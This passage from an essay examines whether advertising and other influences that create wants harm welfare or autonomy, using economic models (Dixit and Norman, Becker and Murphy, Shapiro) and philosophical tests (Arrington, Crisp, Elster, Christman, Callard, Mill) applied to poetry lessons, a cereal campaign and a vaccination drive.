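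In the working paper, Kuhn and his co-authors also asked people how happy they were. Six months after the draw, winners were no happier than other people, and their neighbours were no less happy. Galbraith might have welcomed the first result, since it suggests that a good deal of extra money had not made people lastingly happier. The second fits his argument less well, because emulation is supposed to make people discontented with what they have. But it is not decisive, because if only about 7 households in 100 bought a car because of a neighbour's win, even a noticeable fall in their happiness would hardly change the average.

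### Are people less satisfied where firms advertise more?

Chloe Michel, Michelle Sovinsky, Eugenio Proto and Andrew Oswald tested the link between advertising and discontent in *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (2019). They combined national figures on advertising spending with life satisfaction surveys of more than 900,000 people in 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011. They asked whether people in the same country became less satisfied after advertising there had increased, rather than comparing countries, which differ in many other ways. They allowed for people's personal circumstances, changes that affected all the countries in a given year, and national economic conditions.

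Increases in advertising were followed by falls in life satisfaction. Michel and her co-authors estimated that if a country doubled its advertising, satisfaction would drop by about 3%. The surveys offered four answers, from "not at all satisfied" (1) to "very satisfied" (4). If the average answer is 3, a 3% fall is equivalent to 9 people in every 100 moving down by one answer. But doubling is a large change, which would take about 35 years at the rate that real advertising per person grew in the United States after the Second World War, about 2% a year.

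If the relationship is causal, it supports the part of Galbraith's welfare claim for which he gave no evidence, that creating wants does harm that the goods do not fully make up for. Michel and her co-authors suggest that advertising may keep people dissatisfied by giving them endless desires. But firms advertise most at the top of a boom, and a slump often follows. In all five countries that Wang and Gambaro studied, advertising peaked in 2000 and then fell for two or three years after internet companies collapsed. People may have become less satisfied in those years because they feared for their jobs, and the advertising before the slump would then look like the cause of their lower satisfaction. Adjusting for national output and unemployment removes some of this problem, but perhaps not all, since people can start to worry before they lose their jobs.

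An experiment avoids the difficulty. For years, Facebook has shown no advertisements to a randomly chosen 0.5% of its users. Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), recruited 53,166 people from this group and from ordinary users, and measured how much each would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. Some of the offers were real, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median was about 32 dollars and did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study was large enough to detect a difference of a little over 3 dollars, so the advertisements cannot have reduced the value of Facebook to the typical user by much more than a tenth.

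Brynjolfsson and his co-authors conclude that users either do not mind the advertisements much or get something useful from them, such as news of products they like. This supports the view that advertising is mostly harmless. Because Facebook assigned users at random, the experiment is also far better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of national trends. But it is a seriously limited test of Galbraith's argument. Users who saw no advertisements on Facebook still saw them on television, in the street and on other websites, so the experiment compares people who saw many with people who saw somewhat fewer. It also cannot detect wants that spread from one person to another. If an advertisement persuades a woman to buy new garden furniture, her neighbour may envy it even though he is in the group that sees no advertisements on Facebook.

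The two studies also measured different things, so both could be right. Michel and her co-authors measured people's satisfaction with their lives, while Brynjolfsson and his co-authors measured the value people put on Facebook. An advertisement for a holiday could make a man less content with his own life but just as unwilling to give up Facebook, because his friends are there. He might even want Facebook more if he spent his evenings looking at holiday pictures on it. The price he put on Facebook would not show his discontent. Users who had seen years of advertisements also set that price according to whatever tastes the advertisements had given them.

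## How can welfare be judged when a product changes the taste it serves?

Suppose a man would not give up his free Saturdays for a second car. A car company runs a long campaign, his tastes change, and a year later he is working Saturdays to pay for the car and thinks it a good exchange. He is worse off by his earlier tastes and better off by his later ones. Under consumer sovereignty, economists judge his welfare by his own preferences, but that principle does not settle which of his two sets of preferences to use.

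Economists usually take whatever preferences people have at the time. Here that gives strange advice. An economist who studied the campaign in advance would call it harmful, and the same economist would call it a success a year later, having learned nothing new about cars or Saturdays. Any campaign could earn a good verdict simply by working. (People who score an AI system by the ratings of users whose tastes it has changed face the same difficulty.)

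Judging both outcomes by the old tastes, and then both by the new ones, is more consistent. Neither calculation shows whether the man is happier now, with his car and his new tastes, than he was with his Saturdays and his old tastes. In chapter 10, Galbraith describes economists' refusal to make this kind of comparison between different times.

### Dixit and Norman's calculation

In 1928, the economist Dorothea Braithwaite judged advertising by the tastes buyers had before it changed them. According to Bagwell's (2003) survey, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, she showed that a monopolist's advertising harms buyers unless it lowers the price, because they pay more for the extra units than those units are worth by their original tastes. Someone who thinks the later tastes are an equally good standard can reject this conclusion.

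In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Dixit and Norman argued that under a wide range of plausible conditions firms advertise too much, even when welfare is judged by the tastes the advertising has produced.

Suppose a monopolist spends A dollars on advertising and sells Q units at price p, and that producing them costs C(Q). Its profit is pQ − C(Q) − A. Advertising affects both the price and the quantity, so let p′ and Q′ be the amounts by which one more dollar of advertising raises them, and let c be the cost of producing one more unit. The firm keeps adding to its advertising until the last dollar no longer raises profit, which happens when

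(p − c)Q′ + Qp′ − 1 = 0.

The first term is the profit on the extra units the firm sells. The second is the extra money it collects by charging more for all its units, and the 1 is the dollar it spent.

For society as a whole, the middle term drops out. When the price of something people would have bought anyway goes up, the firm gains exactly what the buyers lose. The extra units do matter. By later tastes, buyers value the last unit at its price p, since they are only just willing to pay that much, so each extra unit adds p − c. The last dollar of advertising therefore changes welfare by

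(p − c)Q′ − 1 = −Qp′,

where the equality comes from the firm's own condition. If advertising raises the price, p′ is positive and the last dollar is wasteful. By earlier tastes it is more wasteful still, because buyers would then have valued the extra units at less than p.

Dixit and Norman count the firm's profit as part of welfare, so their result does not depend on a dislike of monopolists. A 1976 draft of their paper, *Advertising and Welfare*, reports that the case against advertising is stronger with a few rival firms in place of the monopolist, and stronger again with many. One reason is that each rival also advertises to take customers from the others, so together they spend more than would maximise their joint profit.

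### A campaign that costs ten dollars

Suppose a monopolist sells a product that costs nothing to make. Demand is initially P = 10 − Q, so buyers value the first unit at about 10 dollars and each further unit at about a dollar less than the one before. The monopolist earns the most by selling 5 units at 5 dollars each. It then spends 10 dollars on a campaign that raises demand to P = 14 − Q, and now earns the most by selling 7 units at 7 dollars each.

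Q units are worth 10Q − Q²/2 to buyers by their earlier tastes and 14Q − Q²/2 by their later tastes. The net value in the table is the value of the units to buyers minus the cost of the campaign.

| | 5 units, no campaign | 7 units, with campaign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit | 25 | 39 | +14 |
| Buyers' gain, earlier tastes | 12.5 | −3.5 | −16 |
| Buyers' gain, later tastes | 32.5 | 24.5 | −8 |
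| Net value, earlier tastes | 37.5 | 35.5 | −2 |
| Net value, later tastes | 57.5 | 63.5 | +6 |

Whether the campaign was worthwhile overall depends on whether we use the buyers' earlier or later tastes, but the buyers lose either way. Even after they have come to want the product more, they would rather have 5 units at the old price than 7 at the new one. By their later tastes, there is an overall gain only because the firm gained more than the buyers lost.

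Steedman, in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, describes a trade in which persuasion leaves the persuaded side worse off, whichever tastes are used to judge. Suppose, for example, that a grower has 100 apples and a baker has 100 loaves. The baker thinks an apple is worth one loaf, so they trade one for one. The grower likes to eat equal amounts of each, and trades until both have 50 apples and 50 loaves. Suppose instead that the grower first uses up 4 apples persuading the baker that an apple is worth two loaves. At the new rate, the grower sells 32 apples for 64 loaves and has 64 of each. The baker is left with 32 apples and 36 loaves, less of both than without the persuasion.

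By his later tastes, the baker's 32 apples are worth 64 loaves, which together with his 36 loaves makes 100. So he has gained nothing from a trade he now thinks fair. We can judge cases like this without choosing between earlier and later tastes, although Steedman points out that they depend on the details. If the grower wanted less of one good as he grew richer, the baker might end up with more of it.

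The monopoly example supports Galbraith's larger argument less well than it might seem to. He thought a rich country produces too many private goods, but the monopolist produces too few. Since the product costs nothing to make, the ideal output is 10 units by buyers' earlier tastes and 14 by their later ones, but buyers never get more than 7. The two extra units are worth having by either standard, and the waste is the 10 dollars the firm spent to sell them.

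Hayek can accept the later tastes, as he accepted a learned taste for Jane Austen, and count the whole campaign as a gain of 6. Dixit and Norman accept those tastes too, but still find that the last part of the spending was wasted. A good defence of the taste therefore does not by itself justify everything a firm spends to spread it.

### Why the last dollar loses when the campaign gains

The two extra units are worth $16 by later tastes, and the campaign cost $10. Each dollar of advertising therefore produced $1.60 worth of goods on average, though the last dollar may have produced much less.

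Suppose that 10 dollars is also the amount of advertising that maximises the firm's profit. The last dollar of advertising then brings in exactly one more dollar of revenue. With this kind of demand, price and quantity always rise by the same amount. Since both are 7, half the new revenue comes from selling slightly more and half from charging slightly more for the 7 units the firm was already selling. Buyers get more of the product only in return for the first half. Society therefore spends a dollar on advertising and gets 50 cents of value by later tastes, or about 21 cents by earlier tastes, on which a further unit is worth 3 dollars instead of 7.

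The firm should therefore have run a somewhat smaller campaign, even if we judge entirely by later tastes. It had no reason to do so, because it kept the other 50 cents.

The choice between the two standards also matters much less when a campaign is small. Suppose a 75-cent campaign moves demand only from P = 10 − Q to P = 10.2 − Q. The firm sells 5.1 units at $5.10, takes in $1.01 more than before, and gains 26 cents after paying for the campaign. The extra tenth of a unit is worth about 50 cents by earlier tastes and 52 cents by later ones, so society loses about 25 cents either way. This illustrates Dixit and Norman's claim that profitability is necessary but not sufficient for a small amount of advertising to benefit society.

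### Is the argument circular?

Richard Schmalensee, one of the economists who had found little sign that advertising raises total consumption, thought the argument that there is too much advertising assumed its own conclusion. In *Advertising and Market Structure* (Schmalensee, 1982), he says the conclusion follows automatically if we take people's true tastes to be those they had with no advertising. If we instead took them to be the tastes people would have after an infinite amount of advertising, it would follow just as quickly that there is too little.

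He reaches this result by assuming that advertising has no effect on the price, since he knew of little convincing evidence either way. But the argument from later tastes depends on that effect. If p′ is zero, −Qp′ is also zero, and the firm advertises exactly the right amount judged by later tastes. If advertising raises the price, there is too much of it judged by later tastes, and this conclusion doesn't require treating the earlier tastes as the true ones. Someone could still avoid the conclusion by appealing to the tastes that even more advertising would have produced, but it is hard to see why anyone's welfare should depend on preferences that nobody has yet had.

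So the result depends on whether advertising raises prices, and it may not. In the simple model of persuasion in Bagwell's survey, prices rise when each further unit costs at least as much to make as the last, but they may fall if producing more makes each unit much cheaper. Schmalensee mentions Lee Benham's finding that eyeglasses cost more than average in American states that banned advertisements for them. But those advertisements seem to have helped buyers find cheaper glasses and probably did little to change how much anyone wanted to see clearly, so they are poor evidence about the kind of advertising Galbraith had in mind.

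### A violin and two bidders

Carl Shapiro (1980), in a comment also called *Advertising and Welfare*, objected instead that Dixit and Norman's analysis fails when there is more than one consumer. It assumes that the people who had the product before the campaign are the ones who should have had it, judged by tastes after the campaign, and this is generally untrue.

Suppose a dealer has one violin. Ann would pay 60 dollars for it and Ben would pay 50, so Ann gets it for 60. If the dealer first spends 20 dollars on advertising, Ann will still pay 60 but Ben will now pay 90, so he gets it. Judged by their tastes after the advertising, the violin has gone to the person who values it 30 dollars more, and subtracting the 20 dollars spent leaves a net gain of 10. An economist who looked only at total sales would miss this gain and count the 20 dollars as waste, because the dealer sells one violin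 either way, only at a higher price after advertising.

Shapiro is right that Dixit and Norman miss this gain. Galbraith would have found it a strange gain to claim, because before the advertisement the violin was already with the person who wanted it more. The campaign made that arrangement inefficient and then corrected it. Judged by the earlier tastes, the campaign caused a loss of 30 dollars, 10 from moving the violin to the person who wanted it less and 20 from the cost of the campaign itself.

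### Tastes that never change

In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker denied that advertising changes tastes, so they did not have to choose between judging welfare by earlier tastes and judging it by later ones. In their version of the complementary view, people use the goods they buy to produce the more basic things they want, such as prestige.

In Bagwell's version of their model, a household that buys X units of an advertised good gets an amount Z = g(A)X of what it really wants, where g(A) rises with advertising, A. If advertising raises the prestige a watch gives its owner from one unit to one and a half, the household may buy the watch because the same money now buys more prestige.

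If this theory is right, the man with the car never had two sets of tastes, and Galbraith's dependence effect does not exist in the form he described. But almost any change in what people buy fits the theory. An economist who sees a man start to buy watches can always say that his ability to get prestige from them must have changed. Bagwell notes that specific predictions often depend on assumptions about household production that nobody can observe.

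Stigler and Becker also write that advertising makes the household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more from the product. Such a belief is enough to explain why people buy, but someone who wrongly believes that a watch brings prestige gains none from it. Even when the belief is correct, society may gain little if prestige is relative. When every watchmaker advertises, each buyer may own a more impressive watch but have no more prestige than before.

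Hayek would welcome their conclusion but could hardly accept their premise, since his reply to Galbraith began from the fact that people learn nearly all their wants. He could restate the premise in his own terms, though, because a pupil who learns to read poetry gets more out of a poem than he did before, whether we call that a new taste or a new skill.

### Advertisements people would pay to avoid

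Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, kept the assumption of stable preferences but treated an advertisement as something people consume with the product, like butter with bread. More of one makes people want more of the other. An advertisement may, however, lower a person's satisfaction even as it makes him want the product more.

As with the household that advertising made discontented, purchases do not show whether the advertisement has made buyers better off. In the monopoly example, the demand line after the campaign shows how much buyers value each extra unit, but not their total satisfaction. Their total satisfaction from Q units could be 14Q − Q²/2 + k, and they would buy the same 7 units whatever the value of k. If k is zero, the advertisement has made the product better for them, and net value has risen from 37.5 to 63.5. If k is −30, because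 the advertisement has made them discontented with everything else they own, net value has fallen to 33.5.

Franklin Fisher and John McGowan had made a related objection to Dixit and Norman in 1979, arguing that economists should count any satisfaction the advertising itself gives. Dixit and Norman thought this improper. Their method compares two outcomes by one fixed set of tastes, so it leaves out k. Becker and Murphy's method has to include k, which makes it the better framework for Galbraith's claim that welfare may be no higher after a want has been created and met, though using it requires finding out what k is.

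Becker and Murphy propose to judge an advertisement by what people will pay to see it. People will pay to see an advertisement that is a good, but they have to be compensated for watching one that is a bad, which television companies do by supplying free programmes. In *becker and murphy on advertising* (Quiggin, 2006), the economist John Quiggin accepts that an advertisement can improve a pair of shoes by making the wearer feel like a basketball star, but adds that one that makes people discontented with what they already have will sell shoes just as well. He concludes that, by this test, most of what we think of as advertising is a bad.

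Becker and Murphy's test is ingenious, but the price a viewer asks for watching advertisements reflects only the effects she expects. She may want payment because advertisements are dull, yet ask for nothing extra for the dissatisfaction with her kitchen that she will feel next month. The price also leaves out effects on people whom nobody pays, such as those who see an advertisement on a passing bus or the neighbour who envies her new kitchen. The Facebook users who valued the site about equally with and without advertisements were taking a similar test, so their answers are open to the same doubt.

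Becker and Murphy also conclude that a monopolist supplies too little advertising if the advertisement is a good and does not raise the product's price, because buyers get some benefit that the firm cannot charge them for. The three approaches therefore each give a different answer in the simplest case, where advertising increases sales without changing the price.

| How the economist judges buyers' welfare | The last dollar of advertising |
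|---|---|
| By earlier tastes | Too much |
| By later tastes | Exactly right |
| By one fixed taste that the advertisement helps to satisfy | Too little |

Even an economist who knew every price and every sale would have to decide how the advertisement affected the buyer before choosing between these answers.

### When choices depend on context

Economists who study inconsistent choices have met much the same problem in the laboratory. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 lives, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. When the certain outcome was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it. Only 22% chose it when the same outcome was described as "400 people will die".

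Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, set out the principles an economist might use to work out what is good for people who choose like this. They use "context" to mean anything that influences a choice but that the economist judges irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as the wording of the question. If we treat having seen an advertisement as a context, we can apply three of their principles to tastes that the advertisement has changed.

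- Consumer sovereignty: in each context, whatever the person chooses there is better for him.
- Normative context-independence: what is better for him is the same in every context.
- Normative individualism: an option can be better for him only if he would choose it in at least one context, and if he would choose it in all of them, it is better.

All three principles are compatible if a person's choices stay the same across contexts. If his choices change, consumer sovereignty conflicts with normative context-independence. Consumer sovereignty implies that free Saturdays are better for the man before the campaign and that the car is better for him afterwards. Normative context-independence requires the same answer at both times, but doesn't determine which option is better.

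Normative individualism is more modest and more useful. It cannot settle the man's case, because he would choose differently before and after his tastes changed. But with either their old or new tastes, the monopolist's customers would prefer 5 units at the old price to 7 at the new one, and the baker would prefer his original 50 apples and 50 loaves. If the contexts before and after the persuasion are the only ones to consider, we can say it left them worse off without having to choose between their earlier and later tastes.

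The principle doesn't settle the case of Hayek's pupil and his poetry lessons either. This helps Hayek somewhat, because Galbraith cannot use the principle to condemn the car without also condemning the poetry. To judge either case, an economist has to decide which influences are mere context. Galbraith would count the car company's campaign as context, while Hayek would say that what people have learned to like is part of who they are. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev make clear that this decision is the economist's own judgment, which the person concerned might not share.

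The laboratory cases are also easier than Galbraith's in one way, because an experimenter can show someone both descriptions of the disease programme and ask which answer he stands by. A man who has come to love opera can't return to the indifference he felt at eighteen and choose again.

### Finding out what one likes

People may also choose differently later because they have learned more about what they like. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, build a model in which a person's true tastes never change but she does not know them. She estimates them from how much she has enjoyed the things she has tried. A firm or platform decides which things she gets to try and in what combinations.

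The combinations matter because a viewer notices only how much she enjoyed the whole bundle. Suppose she thinks a thriller is worth 6 to her and a documentary 2, when each is actually worth 4. A platform offers her one of each every evening. She expects 8 and, apart from chance variation, gets 8, so she goes on overvaluing thrillers however many evenings she spends this way. If the platform showed her one film at a time, she would soon notice both mistakes.

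A platform can slow a consumer's learning without knowing her tastes. According to Della Lena and colleagues, the most effective way is to keep offering popular items together with the other popular items people usually have with them. To speed up her learning, the platform should offer combinations unlike those she has had before. They suggest that recommendation systems could deliberately add some of this variety.

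In this model, the consumer's earlier and later preferences are both estimates, so neither is authoritative in itself. The later ones are usually better if she has tried a variety of things, but they may be no better, or worse, if someone has arranged her experience to mislead her. Della Lena and colleagues apply the model to a monopolist and find that mistaken preferences only move money between her and the firm when they change the price she will pay, but can leave both worse off when they change which goods she gets.

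This gives Galbraith an argument that does not require anyone's tastes to change. A firm can sustain demand for a product by controlling what else people try, and that demand is then poor evidence of what they would enjoy most. The model is close to Douglas's reading of contrived wants as mistakes about one's own preferences, but it adds an account of how the mistakes might last. It also helps Hayek somewhat, because the many producers, neighbours and teachers in his reply are a likely source of varied experience. His argument is much weaker where one platform selects most of what a person sees.

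The argument here assumes, as Stigler and Becker do, that people's true tastes are fixed. That assumption matters for how we interpret Crosland's love of opera. He may always have been someone who would enjoy opera once he had heard enough of it. Or years of listening may have created the taste, in which case he had no hidden taste to discover at eighteen. He would buy the same tickets in both cases, so his purchases can't show which explanation is right.

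## What separates teaching a taste from manipulating one?

Crosland was glad that other people had given him a taste for opera. A man who wants a certain breakfast cereal because he saw a champion runner eat it on television may be less glad when somebody points this out. Both men learned a want from others, so if something went wrong in the second case, the problem must be how the second man learned the want or what he learned to want.

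Philosophers have proposed several tests that might tell such cases apart. We can compare them by trying each on the same three cases.

- A teacher makes ten-year-olds learn poems by heart and reads to them with obvious pleasure. Like the pupils in Hayek's example, some of them would never have cared for poetry otherwise, and a few still read it at fifty.
- A company launches a cereal with months of television advertisements in which a champion runner eats it. The advertisements give no facts about the cereal.
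- A health department runs a vaccination drive of the kind Crosland mentioned, using accurate figures and a photograph of a child who has the disease.

### Wants a person would disown

The American philosopher Robert Arrington defended most advertising. His paper *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982) begins from Hayek's point that a want can be a person's own even if his culture gave it to him. Arrington had not always liked Erik Satie's music, but the liking was his own from the moment it struck him. He therefore needed something other than a want's origin to tell whether it is a person's own.

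Arrington draws on Harry Frankfurt, who observed that people have desires about their desires. A kleptomaniac wants to steal but wishes he didn't, so the desire is in a sense foreign to him. If someone wants a cereal and has no objection to wanting it, the desire is his own. Arrington thinks most wants that come from advertising are of this second kind, because people buy the same product again without regret.

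Arrington gives similar answers about rational and free choice. He considers a choice rational if it rests on information about how to satisfy desires the person already has. If a woman wants to feel adventurous and a lipstick gives her that feeling, she got what she paid for. A person chooses freely if he can give reasons that justify the choice in his own mind. Advertising takes away that freedom only when it produces a compulsion, as it would if Arrington bought a Mazda sports car knowing that his family would go hungry as a result.

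Arrington's last test is for control. One person controls another if he intends her to act in a certain way, his intention brings the act about, and he also intends to ensure that every condition necessary for the act is met. Brainwashers try to secure all these conditions. Teachers only influence their pupils, since the result also depends on what interests them. Arrington groups advertisers with teachers because advertisers rely on desires for youth, power or adventure that people already have. In a note he concedes that advertisers who deliberately mould people's basic tastes do control them.

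The cereal company does well on all of this, but the poetry teacher does rather badly on the test for control. The law makes the children attend, and she picks the poems and keeps children in at lunch if they haven't learned them. The company has a thirty-second advertisement, and the viewer can leave the room while it plays. The teacher still depends on her pupils' interests, but a brainwasher also depends on his victim's fear of pain or need for sleep. Nobody arranges every necessary condition of another person's action, so on a strict reading of Arrington's test, even a brainwasher doesn't control his victim.

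### Reasons a person could accept

Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher, thought Arrington had set the standard for autonomy too low. In *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), he argues that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and makes it impossible for them to decide. By persuasive advertising he means subliminal messages, endless repetition, and images that link a product to unconscious desires for things like power and sex. He contrasts this with reading about a clothes sale, going to the shop, and buying a jacket because its colour suits his own taste and he can afford it.

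Crisp's most extreme example is a cinema in New Jersey that supposedly flashed advertisements for ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and sold much more of it in the intermission. The story is doubtful, because James Vicary, the market researcher behind the most famous claim of this kind, later admitted that he had collected too little data to show anything. But if the technique had worked, Crisp thinks it would have been wrong because the customers would have bought ice cream without having decided to.

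In the full essay, which Vaidya reprints in *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*, Crisp gives his own account of control, in which one person controls another by causing her to act for reasons she could not accept as good ones. A student can learn that she holds a belief because of her education and still hold it, but a victim of brainwashing cannot keep his belief once he accepts the true explanation of it. Crisp expects that the people in the cinema, though, would still crave ice cream after learning about the messages, but would no longer accept the craving and would resent the management.

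The poetry teacher does much better by this standard. A man who realises that he loves Keats because his teacher did has no reason to think less of Keats. Most parents could learn that the health department chose its photograph to upset them and still think they were right to vaccinate. But the man who chose his cereal because a runner paid by the company was eating it has a poor reason for his choice, and he may be embarrassed to find that he has no other.

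A viewer may not care that advertisers manipulated him into wanting something. Crisp says that many people have a strong desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason, so they would disown wants that advertisers had given them this way. If someone claims to lack this desire, Crisp suggests that he ought to have it and that its absence may itself be a sign of profound manipulation. This makes the claim very hard to test, because Crisp can count a viewer's resentment as evidence of manipulation and his indifference as evidence of deeper manipulation.

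The words "for no good reason" also need explaining. Crisp probably means a reason that the people affected would themselves accept. He allows that an actor manipulates his audience through unconscious body language, but the audience came to the theatre to be moved and accepts it. Parents did not ask the health department to upset them, but most would accept its reason, which is to save lives. If saving lives were enough by itself, Crisp's test would permit manipulation whenever the aim was good, and would do little to defend autonomy. Crisp himself does not think a benefit is enough, since he says people would refuse to let somebody else run their lives even if their lives went better in every other way.

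Crisp also exaggerates what advertisers can do. He writes that persuasive advertising "can be used to sell anything regardless of its nature or quality", but in the study of established brands, more television advertising usually raised sales very little. People who watch ordinary commercials evidently still make decisions. The more modest description in *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy* fits the runner better. It calls an advertisement irrational if it plays on a vulnerability and so appeals to something other than the audience's reason. One such vulnerability is the habit of trusting people we admire, even on subjects they know nothing about.

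But many children also come to poetry because they admire a teacher and try to like what she likes. She at least knows a good deal about poems, whereas the runner may know nothing about cereal, and she expects her pupils to look at the poems for themselves.

### Behind the person's back

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discusses Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has learned nothing about the grapes. He stops wanting them because he can't have them, which Elster calls adaptive preference formation. Elster asks why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies wants formed in this way. Galbraith had asked much the same question about a change in the opposite direction, in which consumers start to want what firms have to sell.

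Elster contrasts the fox with people who knowingly train themselves to want what they can have, such as an injured runner who sets out to enjoy swimming. Elster approves of this and calls it character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the two cases differ but finds that Elster gives several explanations that don't match. One is that the fox's preferences change "behind the back" of the fox. Colburn replies that if this only means unconsciously, it covers far too much, because desires for food and sleep also arise without conscious effort, and nobody thinks them suspect.

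He himself proposes that adaptive preferences come from covert influence, which is influence that the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox can go on believing that the grapes are sour only as long as he doesn't notice that he is consoling himself.

The poetry lessons and the vaccination drive both pass this test, because neither involves an influence that has to stay hidden. A man may not know that he first liked poetry because he wanted his teacher to like him, but he could find out and lose nothing. Parents can see the photograph and know why it is there. The cereal advertisement mostly passes too, because viewers know that the company paid the runner. Many of them could explain how the advertisement is supposed to work, and it works on some of them anyway. The test therefore rules out much less advertising than Crisp wanted to. It does rule out paying a woman to recommend the cereal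 to her friends as if she had discovered it herself, since they would discount her advice if they knew she was paid.

### Would she have resisted?

The tests taken from Frankfurt depend on a person's attitude to a desire she has now. If a hypnotist gave her both a desire for the cereal and a wish to have that desire, she would pass. The philosopher John Christman therefore considers how the desire developed. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) calls this historical component a crucial advance.

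Christman's main condition, which Mele (2020) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that the person did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Further conditions exclude cases in which she was deceiving herself or something kept her from reflecting. The woman under hypnosis does not meet these conditions because the hypnotist made sure she could not reflect on what he was doing.

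Poetry lessons are a difficult case for Christman's condition. Ten-year-olds know that their teacher is trying to make them like poetry, and many resist. Taken literally, the condition implies that a man who resisted the lessons at ten is not autonomous in his love of poetry at fifty. We could ask instead whether he would have resisted if he had already had his present values, but he got some of those from the lessons. We would then have to choose between his earlier and later tastes, which is the same difficulty economists met in judging his welfare.

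A person may also value a taste and hate how she acquired it. Suppose a teacher humiliated a girl in front of the class until she knew her poems. As an adult she loves the poems and thinks nobody should teach children like that. She would have resisted if she could, yet it would be odd to tell her that her love of poetry isn't really hers. Her case suggests that whether a taste is someone's own is a separate question from whether the person who taught it did wrong, although Arrington and Crisp both treat the two questions as nearly the same.

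For the cereal, the answer varies from viewer to viewer. Some wouldn't mind if they thought about the runner, and others would be annoyed enough to buy a different brand. The answer also varies among parents in the vaccination drive, though far fewer would object.

### Working towards a taste

All these tests treat influence as something that happens to a person, and they depend on what she thinks of it. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who do much of the work of changing what they value. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class who does not yet enjoy classical music but wants to. She can't yet hear what is good in the music, so that can't be her reason for listening. She also differs from a classmate who only wants a good grade, because she would think the class had failed if she got the grade and the music still sounded like noise.

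To keep going, the student may promise herself a treat for staying awake until the end of a symphony, or imagine herself as the sort of person who goes to concerts. Callard calls such reasons proleptic. The student acts on them knowing that they are inadequate and stand in for a better reason she hopes to understand later.

This partly avoids the choice between earlier and later tastes. The student was already trying, if only vaguely, to acquire the later taste, so when she ends up loving music she has succeeded. This isn't true of Crosland at eighteen, who had no wish to enjoy opera, or of the ten-year-olds, who want the lesson to end. At the start, only their teacher wants them to love poetry. Some may become aspirants later, once a poem or two has given them a reason to try others.

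Callard describes one good way to acquire a taste but doesn't show that the other ways are bad. People pick up most of their harmless tastes, such as a liking for a breakfast cereal, without any effort. Parents in the vaccination drive don't need a new value, since they already want their children to live. Advertisers can also use aspiration. For example, a distillery can sell expensive whisky to a man who doesn't yet enjoy it but hopes to become someone who does.

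### People who know both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill says that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. This test doesn't depend on how a taste began. Mill wanted to show that some pleasures, such as poetry, are better in kind than others.

His test is also practical for cereal. A researcher could give people the new cereal and their old one in unmarked bowls and ask which they would rather eat. If they choose the old one, the campaign did something other than introduce them to a better breakfast. Arrington would object that unmarked bowls leave out the pleasure of thinking about the runner. If that pleasure is real, as he would argue, then the advertisement is part of what the company sells.

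Mill's method is useless for vaccination. Almost every child will survive with or without the injection, so parents can compare a sore arm with no sore arm, but they cannot observe how the vaccine changed their child's risk of dying. Measuring that requires counting deaths among many vaccinated and unvaccinated children.

Mill's judges are also less independent than they look. Most people who know poetry well enough to compare it with other pleasures have been changed by years of poetry. Mill noticed that many who love the higher pleasures in youth later drift into idleness and selfishness. He replied that they have lost the capacity for the higher pleasures, and so are not choosing the lower ones over them. He may be right about some of them, but this reply lets him discount the judgment of people who tried both kinds and preferred the lower.

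### The three cases together

| Test | Poetry lessons | Cereal campaign | Vaccination drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person accept having the want? (Arrington) | Those who love poetry do | Usually | Yes |
| Could she accept the reasons on which she acted? (Crisp) | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if the photograph is honest |
| Does the influence work only while hidden? (Elster, Colburn) | No | No, unless the company disguises it | No |
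| Did she resist, or would she have? (Christman) | Many pupils did | Some viewers would | Few parents would |
| Did she work towards the value herself? (Callard) | Some pupils, later on | No | She already had it |
| Do people who know both prefer it? (Mill) | Probably | A blind tasting could show | Experience cannot show |

An honest vaccination drive does well on every test that applies to it. The parents act on a value they held before the drive began, and they could learn everything about it without changing their minds. Only Christman's test counts against the poetry lessons, because children are bad judges of what they will later be glad to have learned. It can still be acceptable to teach children something they resist.

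The tests give different results for the cereal commercial, which is some reason to think that an ordinary commercial is a borderline case. It is not hidden, and few people feel violated by it, but it gives them no good reason to want the cereal. In an essay that Vaidya excerpts, the philosopher John Waide accepts Arrington's arguments about autonomy but still objects to such advertisements. He proposes to judge the advertisements by the virtues and vices involved, and complains that they associate goods with friendship, esteem or excitement, which the goods seldom provide. A man who eats the cereal because he wants to be admired like the runner will not be admired any more than before.

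Crisp also thinks that autonomy isn't the only thing that matters. He would condemn all tobacco advertising, even if it only informed, and he gives the example of a liquor store with an honest billboard opposite an alcohol rehabilitation centre. A seller can therefore respect a person's power to decide and still leave her with a want that is bad for her. The teacher who humiliated her pupil, by contrast, gave the girl a good taste by a bad method.

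### When the influence produces the approval

Asking a person later whether she is glad to have a taste doesn't reliably show whether anyone wronged her, mainly because the influence may have produced her approval along with the taste. Arrington took repeat purchases without regret as evidence that buyers accept their wants. Crisp replied that such purchases may only show how well the advertising worked.

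Colburn argues against Frankfurt's approach with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman that doesn't involve selling. A woman was brought up to believe that she ought to obey her husband. She hates washing the dishes and disapproves of herself for hating it. If we go by what she endorses, her wish to be obedient is truly hers and her dislike of washing the dishes isn't. But the dislike may be the one part of her that her upbringing failed to change.

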